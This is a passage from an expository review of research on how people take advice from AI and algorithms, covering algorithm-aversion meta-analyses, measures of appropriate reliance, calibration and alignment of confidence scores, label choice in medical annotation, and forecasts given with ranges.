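Unsurprisingly, people prefer whichever adviser they think is more capable. The top right cell is more informative, because people there favoured humans despite the AI's perceived capability. The theory also did better than some obvious alternatives. Thirteen coders rated how much logic and emotion each decision setting involved, but combinations using those ratings did not reliably predict appreciation. Even in the favourable top left cell, the researchers estimated that 80% of true effects lie between −0.26 and 0.66, so some studies there would still find aversion.

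The other synthesis, *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), was published in a marketing journal. It covers 440 effects from 172 studies with 76,142 participants, and finds a small average aversion of −0.21. The effects vary widely, and Zehnle and colleagues calculate that the effect in a new setting could plausibly fall anywhere from −1.20 (strong aversion) to 0.78 (strong appreciation).

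Much of the aversion depends on whether the human in the comparison is an expert. Four-fifths of the effects compare AI with a human expert, and these average −0.27. The average is 0.01, or no preference, when the human is not an expert. That fits Logg's results reasonably well, because most of her human advisers were lay people. Aversion was also twice as large when the same participants responded to both AI and human (−0.38) as when each responded to only one (−0.19).

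How much the AI does on its own also matters. The average effect was −0.28 when the AI had extensive autonomy and −0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when its autonomy was limited. A third meta-analysis, *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025), pooled 287 effects, with an average of −0.15, and similarly found that people accepted AI more readily when it gave advice than when it carried out the task itself. The overall averages therefore probably overstate people's aversion to advice, which they are free to ignore.

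Comparisons of this kind are fragile because the studies differ in many ways at once. Qin and colleagues found that appreciation was stronger for physical robots than for algorithms, whereas Zehnle and colleagues found that robots drew the most negative responses (−0.83), although from only 13 effects. The abstract of *Not all AI is created equal* also reports that effects shrink in more realistic studies, but the individual comparisons are weak. Aversion averaged −0.16 in studies with real incentives and −0.22 in those without, a gap that could easily be chance, and aversion was slightly larger in field settings than elsewhere.

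### Has aversion faded?

Aversion seems to have declined. Zehnle and colleagues found an average of −0.42 for 2015–2019 and −0.12 from 2020. Feelings about AI improved the most, from −0.60 to −0.17, but feelings and behavioural responses (−0.19) both remained somewhat negative. In the later period, people no longer judged that humans performed better than AI (0.02). Li and colleagues also found that acceptance rose by about 0.02 standard deviations a year, after allowing for other differences between studies.

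However, Zehnle's synthesis ends with articles from 2023 and Qin's with articles from 2022, so both largely describe a time before people routinely asked chatbots for advice. Two papers from 2026 suggest that regular use makes people more comfortable with AI. After a week of seeking advice from chatbots, participants in *Tailored to you* (2026) said they were more comfortable asking a chatbot than a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. The gap was about 0.6 standard deviations for friends and experts and twice that for acquaintances. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), the share of participants who would rather discuss personal matters with a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% over a month of daily AI use.

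People also still value human expertise to some extent. Dolan (2026), in *People trust human nurses more than AI*, reports a study in which people found health advice more credible from nurses than from AI, though the content often mattered more than the source. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), people rated AI-style advice 0.47 standard deviations higher when it was labeled as an expert's than when it had no label. In the forecasting experiment with personal AI assistants, though, the human expert had only a slight advantage.

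Workplace evidence gives less support to the view that familiarity cures aversion. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion: Evidence from Ridesharing Drivers*, studied drivers on a large Asian platform whose AI suggests where to go next. The drivers were less likely to follow a suggestion that conflicted with their experience of that place and time. The AI aims to make the whole system efficient, which may not get each driver the best fare, so it is unclear whether they were wrong to resist.

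None of these studies repeats an older experiment with the same method, so they can't show exactly how much attitudes have changed. Their results are consistent with people having grown comfortable asking AI for advice, while still preferring humans for some personal matters and their own experience where they have it.

### Preferring a source and using its advice

Most of this evidence concerns what people say. Only 67 of the 440 effects in Zehnle's synthesis measure behaviour, and stated preferences can predict it poorly. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, asked people to forecast geopolitical events with advice from different sources. Participants said they preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics. In a second study, they preferred advice that combined the two. None of these preferences affected how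 persuasive the advice was. People responded mainly to how far the advice was from their initial belief and how confident the adviser was compared with them.

Kovach and colleagues also found that people's prior beliefs affect how they respond to an AI's advice. They asked 377 Americans to judge from photographs whether people were over 21, then showed them an AI system's verdict. Participants barely changed their judgments when the verdict confirmed a belief they already held with near certainty, and changed them most when it contradicted such a belief. The pattern was the same whether or not they had information about the AI's accuracy.

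More recently, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with a chatbot, some with another participant, and some with nobody. People rated the chatbot as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by about 0.9 standard deviations on each measure. But average donations did not differ by more than chance could explain. They were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice.

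When the advisers named an amount, the chatbot and the humans suggested almost the same one on average (about £36), so the two groups had little reason to differ. The result therefore doesn't show that people ignore advisers they admire. The chatbot also endorsed what the person already intended in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. People may have liked it partly because it agreed with them, and agreement gives people no reason to change their minds.

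When AI advice differs from what people had planned, they often follow it partway. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 400 South Korean employees divided a hypothetical pension balance among 11 investments, with a bonus that depended on performance. They were then randomly shown either an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation. Four in five revised their portfolios, and nearly all of these moved towards the advice, covering about half the distance. Those given the aggressive advice ended up taking more risk than those given the conservative advice, with no detectable difference in expected return relative to risk. The experiment shows that an arbitrary difference in advice can change how much risk people take, but it shows neither aversion nor appreciation because there was no human adviser for comparison.

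### What aversion still means

The evidence does not show that people generally dislike algorithms. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2025) distinguishes strict aversion, which means preferring human forecasters or decision-makers although algorithms generally do better, from "softer" forms, in which people prefer humans without clear evidence about who does better. Both kinds exist. People lose confidence in a model after seeing it err, and many want a human for decisions that feel personal. Preferring one's own judgement to a model's is weaker evidence of aversion to algorithms, because people also prefer their own judgement to advice from other humans.

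People can show appreciation and aversion at once. In the last experiment in the table of labels, Logg and colleagues told participants that the human advice came from one randomly chosen person, whereas the algorithm drew on the estimates of 314 people. By their reckoning, participants should have given the person's advice a weight of 0.5 and the algorithm's a weight of 1. The actual weights were 0.24 and 0.34. Participants showed appreciation by giving the algorithm more weight than the person, but they also showed aversion, because they fell further short of the weight they should have given the algorithm (by 0.66) than the person (by 0.26). A weight of 1 may be too strict a standard for the algorithm, but its shortfall would still be the larger one under any standard above 0.6.

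Relying more on an algorithm does not always make people more accurate. Suppose someone guesses that the man in the photograph weighs 150 pounds and is then advised that he weighs 163. If she gives the advice a weight of 0.45, as people did with the algorithm label, her final estimate is about 156. With the human label's weight of 0.30, it is about 154, which is further from the truth. If the advice were a badly wrong 137, she would end at about 144 with the algorithm label and 146 with the human label, so relying more on the algorithm would make her less accurate. The experiments that varied only the label could not reveal this problem, because everyone in them received the same advice.

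In *Do We Use Relatively Bad (Algorithmic) Advice?*, Daschner and Obermaier criticize research on increasing the use of algorithmic advice for largely ignoring the risk that the advice is bad. An experiment that addresses this risk has to include both good and bad advice and test whether people treat them differently. Telling people that advice comes from an algorithm can't help them distinguish good advice from bad, since the label applies equally to both.

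## How to tell whether reliance is appropriate

To find out whether people treat good and bad advice differently, a researcher has to know whether a person's first answer, the advice and the final answer were each right. For a question with two possible answers, such as whether an applicant will graduate, this gives eight possible outcomes. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue that only four of them show anything about reliance. The table compares their labels with those of an older scheme, which uses only the advice and the final answer. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 10 used the older scheme and another 10 used the one from Schemmer and colleagues.

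| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Older scheme | Schemmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Overreliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Not counted |
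| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Not counted |

Schemmer and colleagues leave out the cases in which the AI agrees with the person's first answer. If she keeps that answer, nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself, and if she abandons it, she is relying on neither. When she keeps an answer that both got wrong, the older scheme records overreliance, although she would have made the same mistake alone. They think it matters ethically whether the AI caused the mistake. If a doctor gives up a correct diagnosis because of the AI's advice, the AI has done harm that it doesn't do by repeating her own mistake.

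### Two ratios

The four remaining outcomes give two ratios:

relative AI reliance = cases where the person switched to the AI's right answer / cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance = cases where the person kept a right answer / cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong

Both measures run from 0 to 1. A person who scored 1 on both would follow all the correct advice she needed and none of the wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone will achieve this in practice, because some AI errors follow no pattern that a person could detect.

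They tested the ratios on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each of 16 reviews, participants made a judgment, saw an AI system's verdict, and then judged the review again. Half of the participants also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced the verdict. The AI normally got 86% of reviews right, but the researchers chose the 16 so that it got eight right. Participants did not learn how accurate it was.

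| What participants saw | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 29.6% | 71.9% | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Verdict and highlighted words | 38.9% | 69.5% | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Highlighting raised relative AI reliance (p = 0.05), while the small fall in relative self-reliance could easily be chance (p = 0.54). Schemmer and colleagues conclude that highlighting reduced underreliance without simply making people follow the AI more. That may be right, but each ratio has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a real fall of several points in relative self-reliance is still possible.

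They also read the 71.9% in the verdict-only group as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. The other ratio suggests that they could not, because these participants switched to wrong advice in 28.1% of the cases where they could have and to right advice in 29.6%, about as well as they would have done by switching at random. Someone who switches at random in a share *s* of disagreements gets a relative AI reliance of *s* and a relative self-reliance of 1 − *s*, which add up to 1. Only a sum above 1 suggests that a person can tell right advice from wrong. The sum was 1.01 in the verdict-only group and 1.08 among those who saw the highlighting. It was 0.96 for the 223 dermatologists tested on skin images in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025).

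*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), a study of advice from language models, makes a similar comparison by dividing the rate of switching to right advice by the rate of switching to wrong advice. A value below 1 means people were more easily misled than corrected. For the hotel reviews, the ratio is 1.05 without highlighting and 1.27 with it.

Even a sum well above 1 doesn't prove that people can spot an AI's errors. People tend to feel less sure when they are wrong, so someone who switches to the AI's answer whenever she feels unsure will switch more often when switching helps. This habit is useful, but it doesn't require examining the advice closely.

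Researchers need both ratios because an intervention can improve one and worsen the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that relative AI reliance was higher when explanations contained examples than when they pointed to features of the case. But relative self-reliance was between 1.0% and 24.6% lower with examples than with no explanation.

The ratios also don't determine accuracy by themselves, since that depends on how often each kind of disagreement comes up. Let *a* be the share of all cases where the person is first wrong and the AI right, and *b* the share where the person is first right and the AI wrong. If people keep their answer whenever the AI agrees with it, then

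change in accuracy = *a* × relative AI reliance − *b* × (1 − relative self-reliance).

In the hotel experiment, participants were initially slightly more accurate than the AI, so *b* was larger than *a*. People who switched almost at random therefore had more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct, and the verdict-only group ended up slightly less accurate than it began.

### What agreement and weight of advice leave out

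Many studies report simpler figures. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines two of the most common. The *agreement fraction* is the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice, and the *switch fraction* is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes their answer to match the AI's. Each appears in eight of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Neither fraction accounts for whether the advice was right.

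Suppose two admissions officers each judge 100 applicants with a model's help. Each of them first disagrees with the model about 20 applicants, of whom the model is right about 12 and the officer about 8. Both officers switch 10 times. One switches only where the model is right, and gains 10 correct answers. The other switches in all 8 cases where the model is wrong and in 2 where it is right, and so ends up with 6 fewer correct answers than she started with. Both have a switch fraction of 50%, and if they keep their answers whenever the model agrees with them, both have an agreement fraction of 90%. The two ratios tell them apart immediately:

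| | Switch fraction | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer who gains 10 | 50% | 83% | 100% |
| Officer who loses 6 | 50% | 17% | 0% |

Weight of advice has the same gap, because its formula doesn't include the correct answer. A weight of 0.5 is too low if the forecast was exactly right, and too high if the officer's own first estimate was exactly right.

Averaging over many applicants doesn't solve the problem. An officer could reach an average weight of 0.5 by adopting every good forecast and ignoring every bad one, or by doing the reverse. So if a statement of uncertainty leaves the average weight unchanged, it may have made her much more discerning or had no effect. To find out, a researcher has to compare the weight people give to accurate advice with the weight they give to inaccurate advice, as Tse and colleagues did with their two share-price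 algorithms.

### When a calibrated score is no help

Schemmer and colleagues use the ratios to describe behaviour, but they have a separate test for whether reliance is appropriate. The person and the AI together must be more accurate than either alone, which is called complementary performance. Their participants failed this test, since their accuracy after advice did not differ reliably from their accuracy before it. Such failure seems to be normal, as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

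A confidence score may not help if the cases that are hard for the AI are also hard for the person, as the admissions officer's example showed. The same score can therefore help one person much more than another, even if both are equally accurate overall. Suppose an AI reports 90% confidence in 60 cases and gets 54 of them right, and reports 65% confidence in another 40 and gets 26 right. Its scores are perfectly calibrated, and it gets 80 of the 100 cases right. Two experts use it, and each gets 75 right when working alone.

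| | AI right | Expert A right | Expert B right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 cases marked 90% | 54 | 45 (75%) | 51 (85%) |
| 40 cases marked 65% | 26 | 30 (75%) | 24 (60%) |
| All 100 cases | 80 | 75 | 75 |

Expert A should follow the AI where it is 90% confident and trust herself where it is 65% confident. She then gets 54 + 30 = 84 right, more than either could alone.

If Expert B does the same, he gets 54 + 24 = 78, but he would get 80 by following the AI everywhere. If he instead trusts himself on the cases marked 90% and follows the AI on the rest, he gets only 51 + 26 = 77. No rule based on the score alone can beat 80, because the AI is more accurate than he is in both groups.

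Calibration is therefore not enough, because it concerns only the AI. A useful score has to separate the cases where the person is better from the cases where the AI is better. The same AI, with the same scores, can add four correct answers for Expert A and none for Expert B. Researchers who tested only people like Expert B could wrongly conclude that the participants had failed to understand the score.

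The example also shows that even the best use of the score may not bring both ratios to 100%. Expert B does best by following the AI every time, which gives him a relative AI reliance of 100% and a relative self-reliance of 0%. The second ratio makes him look heavily overreliant, even though he is making the best possible use of the score. Expert A's best policy gives her a relative AI reliance of 67.5% and a relative self-reliance of 70%, if her errors and the AI's are independent within each group. She couldn't have used the score to avoid the errors that keep these ratios below 100%.

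Expert B might still be able to get more than 80 cases right if he had some other clue to which cases he gets right and the AI gets wrong. If his errors are also independent of the AI's within each group, he is right in 13 or 14 of the 20 cases that the AI gets wrong.

### Comparing people with the best they could have done

A fairer standard than perfection is the best result that the available information allows. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build such a standard from statistical decision theory. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's advice, knows how often each of the two is right in cases like this one, and picks whichever is more likely to be right. They then compare four scores:

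- The *rational baseline* is the score of the AI alone or the person alone, whichever is higher.
- The *rational benchmark* is the score of the ideal decision-maker.
- The *mis-reliant benchmark* is the score of an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the AI as often as the real person did when the two disagreed, but can choose the best cases in which to do so.
- The *behavioural performance* is the score that the real person achieved.

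The gap between the benchmark and the baseline is the most that anyone could gain from combining the two sources, and it serves as the unit of measurement. The person's shortfall then splits into two parts:

reliance loss = (rational benchmark − mis-reliant benchmark) / (rational benchmark − rational baseline)

discrimination loss = (mis-reliant benchmark − behavioural performance) / (rational benchmark − rational baseline)

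Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

Now suppose Expert A has only the confidence score to go on. The baseline is 80 and the benchmark is 84, so she could gain 4 correct answers. If her errors are independent of the AI's within each group, she and the AI disagree about 35 cases, 18 marked 90% and 17 marked 65%. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI in the 18 cases marked 90%.

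Suppose Expert A follows it in all 35 and gets 80 right. Nobody who always follows the AI could get more, so her discrimination loss is zero and her reliance loss is 4/4, or 100%. Now suppose she follows the AI in 18 of the 35 disagreements but chooses them at random. She is relying on it exactly as often as she should, so she has no reliance loss. But she gets only about 77.6 right, a discrimination loss of 160%. (It exceeds 100% because she has done worse than the AI alone.)

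These two versions of Expert A need different help. Guo and colleagues suggest that people who misjudge how good an AI is overall may benefit from seeing its accuracy on past cases. Someone who follows the AI in the wrong cases needs information that varies from case to case, or a reason to pay more attention to the information she already has.

This approach also accounts for how much a mistake matters. If the person and the AI are equally likely to be right, relying on the AI "too much" doesn't make her less likely to be right. The ratios count every wrong choice equally, even when the two were almost equally likely to be right.

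Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the AI's answers hadn't improved their results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people overreliant. The reanalysis confirms that people followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but nearly all of the gap between their performance and the ideal came from following it on the wrong questions, not from following it too often. People and the AI together did better than either would have alone, but they captured only a small part of the possible gain.

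Another of the experiments, by Lai and Tan, used fake and genuine hotel reviews. The AI was so much more accurate than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker hardly improved on it. No explanation or score could therefore have produced much complementary performance.

The reanalyses probably overstate how much of the loss people could have avoided. Each question or review is unique, so the researchers can't observe how often the AI is right in identical cases. Their main analysis treats the experiment's own data as the complete truth, which gives the ideal decision-maker something close to hindsight. A stricter version that groups similar cases reached the same conclusions, so the broad result for the law questions seems fairly reliable. If most of the loss comes from following the AI in the wrong cases, an uncertainty display that only makes people more cautious, or only more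 trusting, can recover very little of it.

### Scores that conflict with the user's own confidence

Experts usually have a sense of how sure they are, which could be the extra clue that Expert B lacked. But *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves that even a perfectly calibrated AI score can mislead a sensible person who weighs it against her own confidence.

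Imagine a doctor deciding whether to treat each of 200 patients. She has her own view of whether treatment will help, and then she sees a model's estimate of the probability that it will. (The score here is the chance that the answer is "yes", so 40% means that the model leans towards "no".) A sensible doctor follows a consistent rule: if she would treat a patient at a given level of her own confidence and the model's, she would also treat a patient for whom either was higher. Now suppose that treatment helps the following numbers of patients:

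| | Model's estimate 40% | Model's estimate 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor doubtful | 5 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Doctor confident | 35 of 50 | 20 of 50 |

The model is perfectly calibrated, since treatment helps 40 of the 100 patients given 40% and 60 of the 100 given 60%. The doctor's confidence is informative too, since treatment helps 55 of the patients she is confident about and 45 of the others. Yet when the model gives 60% and the doctor is confident, treatment helps only 20 of 50 patients, fewer than when only one of these is true. This could happen if the model detects one sign of a treatable disease and the doctor detects another, but the two signs together point to a different disease.

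The best policy is to treat only when the doctor and the model disagree, which is the right decision for 150 of the 200 patients, but no sensible doctor would do that. The best consistent rule is to treat everyone except the patients for whom both the doctor's confidence and the model's are low, which is right for 140. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that infinitely many situations have this structure. The problem arises because a score can be right on average across all of a doctor's levels of confidence while being badly wrong within each of them.

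They call the missing property *alignment*. A score is perfectly aligned with a user's confidence if the outcome never becomes less frequent when the user's confidence, the model's score or both go up. Some consistent rule is then always the best possible policy. If alignment is imperfect, the loss from following a consistent rule is at most proportional to the worst violation of alignment.

One way to achieve alignment is to calibrate the score separately for each level of the user's confidence, which is a form of *multicalibration*. In the example, the doubtful doctor would see 10% and 80% in place of 40% and 60%, and the confident doctor would see 70% and 40%. Either doctor could then treat whenever the score was above 50% and be right for 150 patients. However, the doctor has to report her confidence before the system can show her a score.

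Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for these patterns in 15,063 predictions that 471 Americans had made with AI advice in an earlier study. The participants identified the period of a painting, sarcasm in online comments, the city in a photograph, or whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In all four tasks, the more confident the AI was, the more they raised their own confidence, much as a sensible person would. They did better than the AI alone only on the city photographs, where alignment was nearly perfect. But the tasks differ in many other ways, and the researchers advise caution about this comparison.

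### A card game with adjustable alignment

In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) designed a game that let them vary alignment while keeping the task the same. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black ones. They stated how confident they were that a card drawn from the pile would be red, and guessed its colour. Then they saw an AI's estimate of the chance of red and could revise both answers. Each correct final guess won a point, worth 12 pence, and each wrong one lost a point.

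The AI was calibrated by design. For every estimate it gave, half of the piles contained somewhat more red cards than the estimate implied and half somewhat fewer, so it was right on average. The researchers varied alignment by choosing which cards to show. In the poorly aligned group, the 21 cards participants saw tended to include too few reds when the pile had more than the AI estimated, and too many when it had fewer. Their confidence therefore tended to mislead them in the rounds where they might have corrected the AI. Another group saw a fair sample, and a third saw one that exaggerated how far the pile differed from the estimate.

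The researchers counted a guess as good if it matched the majority colour of the whole pile, whichever card came up. When the first guess was bad, participants in the two better aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to end with a good one than those in the poorly aligned group.

That is a large effect, but the groups saw different samples of cards as well as differently aligned scores. A fourth group provides a cleaner test because it saw the same misleading samples as the poorly aligned group, but the researchers had recalibrated the AI's score to the player's stated confidence, using data from 302 other players. The chance of a good final guess rose by only about 2 points. The evidence for this rise was strong when the first guess was good and weak when it was bad.

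The recalibration may have helped so little because it was only partly successful. It cut the largest violation of alignment from 0.20 to 0.12, compared with 0.06 in the group that saw fair samples. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect that finer adjustments or more data would do better. Their theory doesn't fully explain the 15-point difference, because the best consistent rule would have been almost equally accurate in every group. Players in the poorly aligned group fell well short of the accuracy they could have achieved with the score they had.

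Alignment may also matter because it makes a score easier to learn from. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) considers someone learning by trial and error when to act on an AI's prediction. Suppose she has 4 levels of confidence and the AI's score has 10 levels. Without alignment, she may have to learn what to do for each of the 40 combinations. With perfect alignment, she only has to learn one cut-off for each of her 4 confidence levels, and should say "yes" when the AI's score is above it.

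The researchers measure losses during learning by *regret*, the total shortfall over *T* decisions compared with someone who knew the best policy from the start. With *H* levels of human confidence and *B* AI scores, any learning method will face some situations in which regret grows at least as fast as √(*HBT*). If alignment is perfect, a simple method keeps regret to the order of √(*HT* log *T*), which doesn't depend on *B*. On data from the card game and an earlier experiment, a learner that assumed perfect alignment could do better than one that didn't, even though the alignment was imperfect. But the learner was an algorithm that found out the right answer after every decision, whereas a doctor who decides against a treatment often never learns whether it would have worked.

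### When the right answer is in doubt

Every measure discussed so far assumes that the researcher knows which answers are right. That assumption is safe for tasks that use commissioned hotel reviews or piles of cards. In medicine, however, the reference answer is often another person's judgement, and following the same advice can count as overreliance under one reference answer and appropriate reliance under another.

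In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once without help and once with an AI whose answers matched the labels in a public database for 35 of the images. The researchers then had a radiologist and two trainee radiologists grade the same images without seeing those labels. The panel judged 23 of the 50 indeterminate, with changes too slight to classify the knee clearly as healthy or diseased.

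Baltay and colleagues measured overreliance as the share of all trials with the AI in which the student ended up agreeing with a wrong prediction. This measure is closer to the older scheme than to the ratios of Schemmer and colleagues, because it includes cases where the student would have been wrong without the AI. Overreliance was 15.6% by the database's labels. Removing the 23 indeterminate images lowered it to 11.4%, and then replacing the database's labels with the panel's on the other 27 lowered it to 7.8%, even though the students' decisions hadn't changed.

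The last step depended on only five images, which the database labelled healthy and the panel labelled diseased. The AI had called three of them diseased, and students had agreed with it in 101 trials. The panel's labels changed these trials from overreliance to appropriate reliance. The AI had called the other two images healthy, and for these the panel's labels changed 51 trials from apparently appropriate reliance to overreliance. The overreliance rate therefore fell overall, even though the panel's labels revealed some mistakes that the original labels had hidden.

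The choice of labels also affected whether the AI seemed to help. By the database's labels, it clearly improved the students' accuracy, from 60.4% to 65.3%. On the 27 images that the panel could classify, accuracy by the panel's labels rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not statistically significant in the main analysis. Most of the original gain came from the indeterminate images, where the AI steered students towards the database's answer because it had been trained on the same database. Whether a model's confidence scores are accurate also depends on the choice of labels, since a model calibrated against one set may be overconfident when judged by another.

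The panel's labels aren't necessarily better than the database's. Its three members often disagreed about the exact grade before they discussed the images, and they tended to see more disease than the database recorded. There is also no neutral way to handle the indeterminate images. If they are left out, every remaining case of overreliance is a student accepting the AI's failure to spot disease. If they count as healthy, 247 of the 354 cases are false alarms that a student accepted. If they count as diseased, there are 533 cases, all of them missed disease.

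## Forecasts given with a range

A model can forecast that two football teams will score 45 points between them, with a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. There is good reason to expect the range to put people off. People often take confidence as a sign of knowledge, and when they can't check who is right, they tend to prefer overconfident advisers to well-calibrated ones. Dietvorst and Bharti's theory also supports this expectation, because the range shows that a near-perfect forecast is unlikely.

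There are also good reasons to expect the opposite. Sports fans know that nobody can be sure of the exact score in advance, so they may find an adviser who admits this more believable. In earlier studies, people trusted scientists' climate projections more when the projections included a 90% interval. But those studies mostly measured people's opinions of the adviser, not their use of the advice.

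### The same best guess, with and without a range

Gaertig and Simmons, in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (2023), tested the two predictions in 12 studies with 17,615 participants, and registered their plans for each study in advance. Participants made their own forecasts, then saw an adviser's best guess for each question. At least half of them, chosen at random, also saw a range around it. The best guess was the same either way. In most studies, participants then chose whether to submit their own forecast or the adviser's, and accurate forecasts earned small bonuses. In two studies, they could revise their forecast freely, and the researchers calculated the weight of advice.

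The table shows how often participants chose the adviser's forecast, except where the figure is a decimal, which is the weight of advice. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| What participants forecast | Participants | Best guess only | Best guess and range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball points | 381 | 32.3% | 35.4% |
| Basketball points | 377 | 18.7% | 25.0%* |
| Basketball points, one choice for all games | 376 | 10.4% | 17.5%* |
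| Baseball hits | 1,076 | 50.6% | 49.6% |
| Baseball hits | 1,222 | 39.6% | 40.5% |
| Baseball hits, random advice | 1,233 | 31.1% | 35.4%* |
| Baseball hits, good or random advice | 1,205 | 30.1% | 32.4% |
| American football points | 1,156 | 35.3% | 39.1%* |
| American football points | 3,842 | 30.4% | 33.1%* |
| American football points | 1,166 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| US deaths from Covid-19 | 3,622 | 0.48 | 0.52* |
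| Other people's preferences, 75% range | 1,959 in all | 34.8% | 40.6%* |
| Other people's preferences, 95% range | | 34.8% | 40.8%* |

In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more when it came with a range, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. The increase was small, about 3 percentage points in the sports studies and 6 in the study of preferences. With or without a range, most people kept their own forecasts, even though the model's were more accurate in every study designed to give good advice. The range therefore did little to reduce underreliance, but the results are evidence against the fear that admitting uncertainty makes people less likely to follow advice.

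### Estimates that fall outside the range

Gaertig and Simmons offer two explanations. One is that people find an adviser more credible for acknowledging uncertainty. The other is that a range lets people check their own estimates. Suppose someone predicts in July 2020 that 170,000 Americans will have died of Covid-19 by 1 August. A model's best guess of 146,000 shows only that she and the model disagree. If she also reads that there is a 95% chance of a figure between 140,000 and 158,000, she learns that the model considers her own estimate very unlikely, and she may start to doubt it. (The actual figure was 152,870.)

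To explore this, the researchers split people's own forecasts by whether they fell inside or outside the adviser's range. For people who had not seen the range, they used the one those people would have seen. Showing the range significantly increased advice-taking among people outside it in eight of the 11 studies where the researchers could make the split, but among people inside it in only two. In the Covid-19 study, showing the range raised the weight of advice from 0.49 to 0.56 among people outside it and lowered the weight from 0.43 to 0.37 among people inside it, who may have felt that the model had confirmed their estimate.

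The split supports the idea that people use the range as a check, but it is less clear that they come to doubt their own forecasts. In the study of preferences, participants rated the accuracy of both forecasts on a nine-point scale before choosing between them. The range raised their average rating of the adviser's forecast from 5.37 to about 5.7, while the average rating of their own stayed at about 5.7. Most of the participants' own forecasts fell outside the range, so that second average should have dropped if they had started to doubt them. They may instead have become more convinced that the adviser was right.

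### Good advice and random advice

Adding a range can make people more likely to follow advice even when the advice is bad. In one baseball study, the advice was a random number between 13 and 26 hits, and participants' own forecasts were more accurate on average. More of them submitted the random number when it came with a 90% range. The range extended nine hits either side, as it did for the good forecasts in other baseball studies, so it made the random numbers look more reliable than they were.

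Another baseball study gave some participants good forecasts and others the same forecasts shifted up or down by five to eight hits. Participants could tell the difference to some extent, choosing the good advice about 8 percentage points more often than the bad. Adding a range made them slightly more willing to take advice, but by almost exactly the same amount whether the advice was good or bad, so it didn't help them judge which advice to use.

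The design of the studies made this likely. Within each sports study the range had the same width for every game, so it held no clue to which forecasts deserved more trust. To see what an informative range could do, suppose that an admissions officer's forecasts have errors with a standard deviation of *s*, the model's have errors with a standard deviation of *m*, the two sets of errors are independent, and neither forecaster tends to guess too high or too low. Her final estimate will be most accurate, on average, if she uses

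weight of advice = *s*² / (*s*² + *m*²).

If *s* is 10 percentiles, her best weights for three applicants might be:

| Model's 90% range | *m* | Best weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
| 8 percentiles either side | 5 | 0.8 |
| 16 percentiles either side | 10 | 0.5 |
| 33 percentiles either side | 20 | 0.2 |

A person who has made her own estimate should move it most of the way to a model's forecast when the forecast's range is narrow, and only a little when the range is wide. If every range extended 16 percentiles either side of the forecast, she should move halfway every time, and the ranges would not help her decide which forecasts to rely on more.

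Gaertig and Simmons did vary the width of the range in the study of preferences, and found that it made no difference. For example, some participants read that there was a 75% chance that between 50 and 62 people out of 100 preferred politics to sports, while others read that there was a 95% chance that the number was between 46 and 66. The researchers suggest that people care more about whether an adviser acknowledges uncertainty than about how much there is. But an adviser who is 75% sure of the narrower range should be about 95% sure of the wider one, so the two ranges express almost the same uncertainty and participants had no reason to treat them differently.

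### When the forecasts go wrong

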